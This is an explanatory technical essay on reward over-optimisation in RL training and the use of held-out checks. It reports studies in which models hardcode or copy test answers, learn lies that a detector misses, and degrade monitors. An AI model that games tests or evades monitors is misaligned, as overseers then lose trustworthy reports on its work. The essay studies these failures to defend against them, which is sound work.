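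Later successes of the KL penalty don't show that it works better than early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues' larger judge-trained model did far better with a penalty than without one, but they compared the two models only at the end of training. An unpenalised run stopped at its best point might have done as well. A fair comparison would match the KL, or use the same held-out check to choose a checkpoint for each method. Until someone does this across a range of settings, the penalty is best seen as a safeguard against training too long, with no established advantage over stopping in time. However, stopping in time requires a reliable check, and a penalty still gives some protection when the check is poor.

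### A geometric rule for when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that needs no measurement of true reward during training. They study small decision problems and represent each policy by its occupancy measure, the same state and action frequencies that Laidlaw and colleagues used for their penalty. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so a reward function is a direction in the space of frequencies, and policies further in that direction earn more. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces in this space.

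Suppose the proxy and true rewards point in directions less than 90° apart. Training starts inside the solid and moves straight along the proxy's direction, so true reward also rises. When training reaches a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. This may lower the true reward. After each later turn, proxy reward rises less per unit of distance, and the risk of losing true reward increases.

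Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most φ. If training is currently moving at an angle ψ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos ψ times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is at an angle of ψ + φ to the path, and the true reward starts to fall once this angle exceeds 90°, which happens when cos ψ is less than sin φ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin φ times its maximum. If φ is 30°, this threshold is half the maximum rate.

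Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds, random environments and decision trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any candidate for the true reward would start to fall, even if most candidates would keep rising. The loss was smaller when φ was small.

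The rule is hard to use on a language model because its states can't be listed, and sampled estimates of occupancy are noisy and take a lot of computation. The developer also needs a valid upper limit on φ. If the limit is too low, the policy can do as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive measure of true reward, such as expert judgement, so independent checks are still needed.

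A developer also can't simply replace occupancy with KL. In Gao and colleagues' runs, proxy reward eventually rose roughly in proportion to √KL, even where gold reward was falling. A developer who waited for the proxy's gain per unit of √KL to shrink would have stopped training too late.

### Training in blocks

Developers can also divide RL training into blocks of limited length and use held-out checks after each block to decide whether to continue. If a block damages the policy, they can return to the checkpoint saved before it. Shorter blocks reduce the amount of training lost this way.

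Blocks alone don't improve the curve of true quality. If training resumes with the same reward model, four short blocks lead to the same place as one long run, and the gate only chooses where to stop. Gao and colleagues consider what happens if a new reward model, trained on the current policy's answers, replaces the old one in each round. Each of k rounds then covers a distance d/k on a fresh copy of the RL curve and gains

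(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single run over the same total distance. On the example curve, where a single run to the peak at d = 2.72 gains 1.36 standard deviations, four rounds add 0.5 × 2.72 × log 4 ≈ 1.88, for a total of 3.24.

The calculation assumes that the coefficients α and β are the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as accurate for the current policy as the first one was for the original. It also assumes that distances in √KL add up across rounds and that the curve holds over very short distances. This last assumption must fail at some point, since the formula gives 10.7 standard deviations for a thousand rounds. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum k, which they did not determine.

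Even under these assumptions, new reward models help only with errors that grow as the policy moves away from their training data. They don't change α, so the steady loss from selecting on noise remains. They also can't correct mistakes that human labellers keep making, because each new reward model learns the same mistakes.

### Four rounds in an experiment

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each of four rounds, they had the gold model compare pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy on the comparisons, and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

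Later rounds were clearly better. In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL for every tested method of combining the preference data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some over-optimisation.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The last proxy therefore had four times as many comparisons as the first, which makes it harder to tell whether fresh data helped or simply more data. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, so freshness seems to matter apart from the amount of data. Averaging the scores or weights of successive proxies added little with the smaller proxies. With the larger ones, taking the average or the lowest score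 worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The most robust starting policy was the original supervised model, restored at the beginning of every round. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

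This result fits poorly with the βd log k calculation, which assumes that each round continues from the last. The version closest to that assumption did worst, while the most successful one restarted each time and gained from a better reward model, not from dividing up the distance. The experiment was not a fair test of short blocks, though, because each round ran well past the point where gold reward peaked in the early rounds, and no gate stopped it. The failure to recover is a reason to use a gate, since a new reward model may not repair a policy that the old one has damaged. For the same reason, a developer should go back to a sound checkpoint before starting the next round.

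Average scores can also make a refreshed proxy look better than it is. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions. In every round, the distributions diverged again at high KL, even in rounds where the averages had become close.

### How long to train the reward model

Each new reward model needs its own training limit. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, and the reward model's validation loss shows the same pattern. Random guessing would give a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

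In other settings, extra passes over the training data make the reward model worse. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and found that test loss began to rise after one or two passes. They attribute the rise to answers that appear in very few comparisons. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. Under the usual model of preferences, C wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, a reward model trained to convergence will rate C infinitely far above A, and a policy trained on that reward will choose C.

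Stopping early avoids this. Zhu and colleagues show that after a single gradient step from equal scores, an answer's reward depends on its wins minus its losses. A's wins exceed its losses by about 460 and C's by 1, so A stays ahead despite its loss to C.

Their own method allows longer training by softening the labels. After each pass, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's current prediction. The model learns the preference for a frequently compared pair before the label changes much, but the label for a rare pair drifts towards "no preference" before the model learns anything from it. In their experiments, gold reward kept growing when a policy was trained on the resulting reward model, but fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary one.

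The method still needs a stopping point. In Zhu and colleagues' equations for a single pair, training settles only when the label is one half and both answers have equal rewards, so endless training would erase even well-supported preferences. Zhu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate validation data. The method also addresses only random noise in the labels, not consistent bias, which they acknowledge may also contribute to over-optimisation.

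## What to hold out and how to split it

A gate between training blocks catches only the failures its held-out material can expose. New prompts scored by the reward model used in training, for example, expose memorised answers but not exploits of that reward model. Developers can hold out several kinds of material, each of which exposes different failures.

| Held out | Failure it can expose | What it can miss |
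|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Memorised answers | Exploits that work on any prompt |
| Sources, topics or periods | Learning that works only on the material in training | Scoring errors that occur everywhere |
| Task families | Exploits that spread to other kinds of work | Exploits specific to the training tasks |
| Hidden tests | Code fitted to the visible tests | Faults that no hidden test triggers |
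| A second reward model or grader | Exploits of the first one | Errors that both make |
| An activation probe | Signs of an exploit inside the model | Exploits unlike the probe's own training examples |

### Prompts, sources and task families

Suppose a developer trains a model to summarise news and has five years of articles from ten newspapers. Holding out random articles tests whether the model can summarise an article it was not trained on. Holding out one whole newspaper tests whether the model depends on a habit of the other nine, such as putting the main point in the first paragraph. Holding out the last year tests the model on new people and events. Splitting by date also prevents a leak. In a random split, a training article from June may report the outcome of a story in a held-out article from May.

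Held-out prompts should also resemble real use. When Bai, Jones and colleagues trained assistants at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reward-model scores on held-out prompts predicted a bigger improvement during RL than crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the difference arose because other models had written the assistant's earlier turns in the held-out prompts, and the policy wrote only the last reply. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the models under test wrote every assistant turn. A developer of a multi-turn assistant should therefore hold out opening requests and let the policy write all the assistant's replies.

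Holding out whole task families matters because an exploit can change form when it spreads to a new kind of task. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models and then trained them with RL on their arithmetic puzzle, before testing them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and used a second model to check the code for answers copied from those tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with copied answers rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Holding out more puzzles and checking for edited files would not have exposed this, because the models had switched from editing tests to copying answers into their code. The figures depend on the second model's judgement, which agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

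### Two preference models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues also tested whether a second reward model could expose exploits of the first. They had about 140,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers chose between two answers, 96,000 about helpfulness and 44,000 about harmlessness. They split the data in half and trained separate reward models, which they call preference models, on each half. The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers then trained policies against a model from the first half and scored the policies' answers with models from the second. The KL penalty was so weak (λ = 0.001) that they thought it might be unnecessary.

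The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy a higher average score than the held-out model did, so part of the reported gain did not carry over to the other half of the data. This can happen while the held-out score is still rising. Larger preference models were more robust.

Raw scores from two reward models can't be compared directly because each model's zero point is arbitrary. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. This aligns the starting points of the score curves but not their slopes, and larger preference models separated good policies from bad ones more sharply. A small held-out model may therefore show a smaller gain even when the policy is not exploiting the reward model it was trained on. Curves that rise together for a while and then separate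 are a better warning sign than a smaller gain alone.

Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been trained independently. Preference models of the same size start from the same pretrained network, and in this experiment they also shared preliminary training on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Both halves of the data contain judgements from the same crowdworkers about answers from the same language models. Bai and colleagues noticed, for instance, that crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A random split would put such choices in both halves, so both preference models could learn to reward invented links, and a policy that invented them would score well on both.

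A small calculation shows how much a shared error can hide. Suppose the training model's score is the sum of true quality, an error that both models share and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If selection on that score raises it by 2, then by the regressional formula given earlier, true quality rises by 1 and each error by 0.5. The held-out model has only the shared error, so its score rises by 1.5. The gap between the two models' gains is 0.5, which is half of the true overstatement of 1. Using different labellers or a different pretrained network for the held-out model would reduce the shared error.

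### Hidden tests

For code, a hidden test suite can replace the second reward model. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, an agent wrote a lookup-table "compiler" that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

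One of the SQL databases in the same benchmark passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, even though it contained no stored answers. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not share information. For example, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that a join had brought in. The hidden tests exposed this because they combined features. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of features (20 features make 190 pairs), which may be why the gap between visible and hidden scores was larger on larger programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible suite, the database's average gap shrank from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's grew by 25, so whether to train on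 a check is a separate decision.

Hidden tests of the same kind as the visible ones are a weaker check. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, reserves 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. The agents often combined a real algorithm with a hack and so passed many of the reserved tests. If a special case affects 5% of inputs, ten random tests have only a 40% chance of hitting it, and a 90% chance takes 45 tests. *EvilGenie* found that language models reading the code detected hacks much better than the reserved tests did, probably because stored answers are easy to see in the code. Reading the code would probably work less well for the SQL database, where each piece looked reasonable by itself, so a developer has reason to use both checks.

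### Graders from other model families

When a language model supplies the reward, a developer can hold out other language models as graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B marking each answer against a rubric. The held-out graders were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three held-out graders rejected:

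| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of what looked like new progress was probably false. The true share may be higher, because a single held-out grader could prevent a rejection. HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations, supports this reading, since the policy's score there peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Rubric Dropout* uses a related measure, the share of all criteria that the training grader credits and the stronger one rejects. Counting only new credits should give an earlier warning, because old and genuine gains don't dilute it.

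Choosing graders from different companies does not make their errors independent. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as many times as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit for criteria with several parts when an answer met only some of them, read claims into the answer that it never made, and accepted a mention of the general topic in place of a specific point. The held-out graders may sometimes make the same errors.

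They also used the same rubric as the training grader, so they didn't check for anything it left out. In the comparison described earlier, after medical training with the stronger grader, judges with the rubric preferred one model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the other on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including things, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. At least one held-out grader should therefore not use the training rubric.

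A developer can test a held-out grader before relying on it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* plants known biases in the training judge so that researchers can observe when a policy begins to exploit them. If a developer secretly made the training grader add a small bonus for some phrase and trained a policy on it, a useful held-out grader would detect the damage soon after the policy began using the phrase more often. This method tests only for the planted fault, but a grader that misses an obvious fault is unlikely to catch subtler ones.

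### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To build one for exploits, a developer runs the model over answers that people have labelled as honest work or exploits, records the activations at one layer and fits the classifier to the labels. Bai and colleagues used this method to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, with a one-layer classifier and only a few harmful examples. They aimed to filter requests, so their result is only indirect evidence that a probe could detect exploits in a policy's own work.

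The labelled answers should come from tasks that appear in neither RL nor the gate, and the developer needs another group of tasks for testing the probe. If every labelled exploit came from a sorting task, the probe might learn to recognise sorting instead of exploits. RL also changes the activations, so a probe that was accurate on the starting model may become unreliable after several blocks. A developer can check this at each gate by labelling a few dozen fresh answers from the current policy. Until there is better evidence, a high probe score is best used as a reason for someone to read the answer.

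### Splitting by group

Developers usually create a held-out set by shuffling the rows of a dataset and setting some aside. This fails when rows are related. Suppose a developer has 200 programming tasks and has written five versions of each. One version might ask for the median of a list of temperatures, and another for the middle value of a set of exam marks. A random split puts 800 versions in training and 200 in the held-out set. The chance that none of the other four versions of a held-out task are in training is about 0.15%. A policy that has memorised a solution to every training task, but can solve only 30% of new tasks, would pass about 99.9% of this held-out set.

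If the developer assigns whole tasks instead, with 160 in training and 40 held out, the same policy passes 30%. However, this reduces the effective sample size. When all versions of a task pass or fail together, 200 versions of 40 tasks provide no more information than 40 items. If the developer has enough tasks, holding out 200 different ones with one version of each is better.

The same principle applies to anything that could reveal an answer across the split. Questions about one document belong in the same group, as do bugs from one code repository and prompts from one customer. Some related items aren't labelled as related, so the developer also has to search for near-duplicates. A program can find close copies by comparing runs of words, and paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. For code, it helps to compare the reference solutions, since differently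 worded tasks may share one. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three should go into the same group, even if A and C look unrelated.

The developer should divide the groups before any training begins, because held-out material can leak through the supervised examples or the reward model's data as well as through the RL prompts. It can also leak through generated prompts, which are easy to overlook. Bai and colleagues added 369,000 prompts written by a language model that was shown about ten human-written prompts at a time as examples. If one of the ten were a held-out prompt, the model could write a close variant of it into the training data. Generating new prompts only from the training groups prevents this.

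### Training, gate and final sets

Training in blocks needs a third set, because the developer uses the held-out set to make decisions. If the search in Zhao and colleagues' compiler task had chosen between versions by their hidden-test scores, it would have kept the genuine compiler. But the winning score would partly reflect the selection, so the developer would need different tests to find out how good the compiler was.

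Splitting the data into training, gate and final sets addresses this. The training set supplies the prompts and rewards for RL, and developers can read the model's outputs on it as often as they like. They use the gate set to decide whether each training block may continue and which checkpoint to keep. They leave the final set unused until they have chosen a candidate for release, then use it once to estimate the candidate's quality. If the candidate fails and they change the training in response, the final set has become a gate set, and the next candidate needs a new final set.

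People can leak a gate set without putting any of it into the training data. An engineer who reads the failures and writes training tasks to fix them has passed information from one set to the other. That may be a sensible use of the failures, but those items can no longer show whether the fix works more widely. One option is to read only part of the gate set and keep the rest unread to test fixes.

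### Wear from repeated use

Each time a developer consults the gate set, there is another chance of keeping a checkpoint that happened to suit those particular items. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can go. For a checkpoint with a true pass rate p and an observed pass rate p̂ on n independent items,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)). With 200 items, the margin is 9.6 points for one checkpoint chosen in advance. With 40 independent items, as in the grouped example, it would be 21.5 points. For 95% confidence that the results for k checkpoints are all within the margin, the developer replaces 0.05 with 0.05/k. For 20 checkpoints and 200 items, the margin is 12.9 points.

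These are worst-case limits, and the typical error is smaller. If 20 independent checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 70%, the standard deviation of each observed rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint will appear to pass about 76% of the items, which overstates its true rate by about 6 points. Checkpoints from the same run tend to pass the same items, which reduces the effect. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement would be about 3 points.

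Both calculations assume that the developer fixed the 20 checkpoints before seeing any results. In practice, a developer sees a score, changes λ or the training data because of it, and trains a new checkpoint. That checkpoint now depends on the luck in the gate set. A valid margin has to cover every checkpoint that the developer might have trained after a different result:

| What the developer does at each of 20 gates | Checkpoints to cover | Margin with 200 items |
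|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed plan and stops at the first failure | 20 | 12.9 points |
| Sees pass or fail and may change the training | About 1 million | 20.9 points |
| Sees the exact score and may change the training | About 201¹⁹ | 51 points |

The last margin is too wide for the guarantee to be useful. Real developers don't respond differently to every possible score, so they will usually lose much less. Still, the table is a good reason to have the gate report only pass or fail and to decide in advance what happens after each result.

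Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *The reusable holdout* that a held-out set can badly mislead someone who keeps consulting it. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the labels. The analyst built a classifier from 500 attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets. The classifier was about 63% accurate on the held-out set, but could do no better than 50% on new data.

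Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the held-out set. For each question, it compares the results on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out result with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the held-out set can no longer be used. In the simulation, this kept the reported accuracy near the true 50%.

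Thresholdout is hard to apply to a small gate set. The developer must run the same realised check on training prompts and held-out prompts, which means writing hidden tests for some training tasks too. The noise must also be large compared with the effect of any single item. With 200 items, one item moves the score by half a percentage point, so adequate noise could add several points to a margin that is already wide. A developer with thousands of automatically checked tasks could use the method, but with only a few hundred tasks it is simpler to limit the number of gates and replace items regularly.

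### When to retire items

An item and its whole group should leave the gate set once the item has entered any training data, appeared in public, or led someone to change the reward or the training tasks. Items that every checkpoint passes no longer help to choose between checkpoints, but some are worth keeping because a later training block could damage an old skill.

The held-out set also wears out gradually, with no single event to mark it, so a developer can replace a fixed share of it, such as a quarter, after every few blocks. New items may be easier or harder than the old ones. Running the same checkpoint on both measures the difference and keeps scores comparable over time.

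A much higher score on the old items suggests that they have leaked or been overused, provided that the new ones come from the same source and are about as difficult. With 200 items of each kind and a pass rate near 70%, chance often produces a gap of several percentage points, and only a gap of about 9 or more is clear evidence. Smaller leaks will go unnoticed in sets of this size, so retiring items on a schedule is safer than waiting for proof.

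## Keeping a check out of training or training on it

A held-out check that exposes a fault could also help to correct it. If a grader reliably detects stored answers, the developer can penalise them in the reward, and the model may stop storing answers. But the model can also learn to store answers in ways the grader misses, and the developer no longer has an independent check that would reveal this.

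AI safety researchers disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) presents both sides of the debate. It quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" because developers need those tools to detect when a model is misbehaving. The essay tentatively recommends training on some checks and keeping others out of training.

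### Rejecting models instead of training on the test

Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that rejecting finished models with a test is very different from putting the test in the loss. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 runs, 10 produce aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 produce misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, 50% of the models that pass are aligned. Since 18% of runs pass, it takes about 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

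Suppose the developer penalises failure in the loss instead. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails the test has parameters very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. A small change to the parameters then removes the penalty, so nearly every run ends in a pass, and perhaps only 10% of the passing models are aligned. He acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about the path that training takes. The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule.

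One of those assumptions is that the base rate of aligned models is high enough for the check to be useful. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, rejecting the models that fail raises the aligned share to only 2%.

The attempts must also be independent, which is unlikely when the same people thought of all the ideas. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none of them do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But every failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work. A model that passes after five failures has a 34% chance of being aligned, and one that passes after ten has a 19% chance.

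Finally, the test must keep measuring the same thing. A developer who studies each failure before choosing the next idea gradually fits the ideas to the test, which makes the test less informative, just as repeated use does to a gate set.

### Why repeated gates are different

Successive checkpoints of one training run are not independent attempts at passing a check. A policy that has learned to store test answers will probably still do so 500 steps later, so checking a later checkpoint mostly tests the same model again.

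Suppose that each run is either aligned or misaligned throughout, that 10% of runs are aligned, as before, and that the test's errors are independent from one gate to the next. A developer who keeps training until a checkpoint passes will accept a misaligned run within ten gates 65% of the time, and an aligned run almost always. Only about 15% of accepted models will be aligned, compared with 50% for separate runs.

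Requiring a pass at every gate has the opposite effect. Almost no misaligned run would pass ten gates in a row, but 65% of aligned runs would fail at least once. These estimates assume that errors at different gates are independent. If the hidden tests lack the inputs that would expose an exploit, a policy that uses the exploit passes every gate for the same reason, so ten passes are no better evidence than one.

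Going back to a saved checkpoint doesn't create an independent attempt either. The repeated block has the same starting weights, prompts and reward, so it may well lead to the same exploit. A developer who wants a more independent attempt has to change at least one of these. Gates are still useful for noticing when a sound policy gets worse, a possibility this calculation leaves out, but MacDermott's 50% doesn't apply to them.

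### When training on the test gives better odds

A reply to MacDermott points out that training on a test can change how many models are aligned as well as how informative the test is. In terms of odds,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds of alignment before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The last fraction is the test's likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the final odds are even and 50% of passing models are aligned. If training on the test reduces the ratio to 2 but raises the base rate to 40%, the final odds are 4 to 3. About 57% of passing models are then aligned, so training on the test is the better choice. If training instead raises the base rate only to 15% and makes the test useless, with a ratio of 1, only 15% of passing models are aligned, which is far worse than the 50% without training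 on the test.

The reply suggests that the first case is more plausible early in training. A weak model may be unable to get round a test that a stronger one could get round easily, and early training may influence which values the model keeps. But nobody knows the real base rates or ratios, so the formula mostly shows what either side would have to establish.

The number of runs a developer can do also matters. With five runs, a developer who reserves the test has a 63% chance that at least one passes. If the developer can do only one run and has to use the result, reserving the test produces an aligned model 10% of the time, while training on it produces one 15% of the time even in the bad case.

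*When should we train against a scheming monitor* reaches a more cautious conclusion, using a formal model that counts undetected misaligned models separately. It concerns monitors for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. In MacDermott's example, a single training run has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, a 9% chance of producing a misaligned model that passes the test and an 81% chance of producing one that fails. If training on the test converts the failing models into the other two kinds in the same 10 to 9 ratio, the chance of an aligned model rises to 53%, but the chance of an undetected misaligned one rises from 9% to 47%.

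The model implies that developers who want to avoid catastrophe should almost never train against such monitors, unless the training generalises well enough to improve the ratio. This argument is strongest for a developer who would stop after a failure, because one who keeps retraining until something passes will end up with an undetected misaligned model half the time anyway.

### Lie detectors and the choice of algorithm

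Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences the training labels. They generated 65,000 examples, each with a prompt containing some facts, a user's question about them, and two responses, one of which contradicts the facts. The detector was an activation probe trained on 5% of the examples. In the simulated labels, a truthful response was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. These values represent labellers who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

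They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these labels. Three of the resulting policies, tested on 100 prompts, show how much the outcome varied:

| Algorithm | Lies that the detector caught | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the second row, the detector catches 57% of lies, so a lie chosen at random earns 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 = 0.29 on average, well below the 1 for telling the truth. The policy must therefore have come to favour the lies that the detector missed. GRPO makes this possible because it scores many responses sampled from the policy, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. DPO policies stayed below 25% deception at realistic detection rates.

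A stronger KL penalty also greatly reduced deception. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, roughly 90% of responses were undetected lies when λ was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as λ rose. The models were already fairly honest before this training, so keeping them close to the reference kept them honest. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports a similar result in a coding environment where models naturally learn to hardcode test cases. Combining sufficiently strong KL and detector penalties reliably produced honest policies.

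Cundy and Gleave recommend training with a detector only if it catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant data, and keeping additional monitors out of the labelling. In their experiment, the researchers knew which responses were lies. A developer who didn't know this and looked only at the training detector could have mistaken the policy with a 93% deception rate for an honest one.

### Activation probes as rewards

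Probes are attractive as rewards because they take little compute and may detect things that a grader can't see in the text. A participant in the discussion of Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) notes that an ordinary reward model with a linear output is already essentially a probe on the network's last layer.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce factual errors in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. One pair of probes located doubtful claims. The model being trained then maintained, retracted or corrected each doubtful claim, and a second pair of probes rewarded good retractions and corrections. Over the first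 300 steps, computing these rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

The complete system, which also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, produced 58% fewer hallucinated claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the policy making fewer errors unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The policy made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so making fewer claims doesn't explain the reduction.

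Prasad and colleagues never trained the policy on the probes that locate doubtful claims. On the trained policy's own answers, they still found 61% of the hallucinations, and 88% of the claims they flagged were wrong. These results are encouraging, but Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so if it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the reward and the evaluation share the error. The researchers checked samples by hand, and they warn that further optimisation might eventually make it easier for the policy to satisfy the probes than to become more accurate.

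Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, looked more directly at what happens to held-out probes. They used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to respond less toxically to toxic comments, choosing the preferred and rejected responses with a text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes. They kept two other probes out of training and trained two new ones afterwards. For each probe, they measured the AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

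| What chose the training pairs | Toxic responses (23% before) | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, held-out probes did worst when no probe was used in training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score pushes the model to preserve the internal features that probes use. But some of the probes' apparent errors could be the classifier's. The classifier that chose the pairs in the first row also determined which responses counted as toxic, and training may have made its labels less reliable.

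The results are also noisy because they come from one training run per method and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four responses. When the researchers instead added a probe penalty to supervised fine-tuning on toxic text, toxicity fell only from 38% to 35%. The held-out AUC was 0.943 to 0.947, slightly below the 0.957 without the penalty.

They conclude that a developer who can train new probes afterwards has little need for an ensemble. Nanda distinguishes training a new probe afterwards from retraining the probe during RL, for instance every 100 steps. He expects that a developer who trains against a frozen probe can fit a new one later, but fears that repeated retraining would eventually produce a model that no probe can read. Retraining the probe would probably also make the RL more effective, so developers would have a reason to do it anyway.

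### Damage to checks that nobody trained on

Keeping a check out of training is not enough if training on another check damages the one kept out. Aether Research's *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026) measures this in a coding task where Qwen3-8B could pass by hardcoding a public test. The researchers subtracted one monitor's suspicion score from the reward and tracked the other monitors. The monitors were two activation probes and two language models, one weak and one strong, which read either the code alone or the code and the reasoning.

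Training on a probe made the language-model monitors worse at telling hacks from honest code, and training on the weak monitors made the probes worse. Training on the strong monitors seemed to make most of the other monitors better. These results account for control runs with no monitor in the reward, in which most monitors also got slightly worse. The margins of error are wide, and the results come from a few dozen runs of one model in one environment, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size for any particular pair of monitors.

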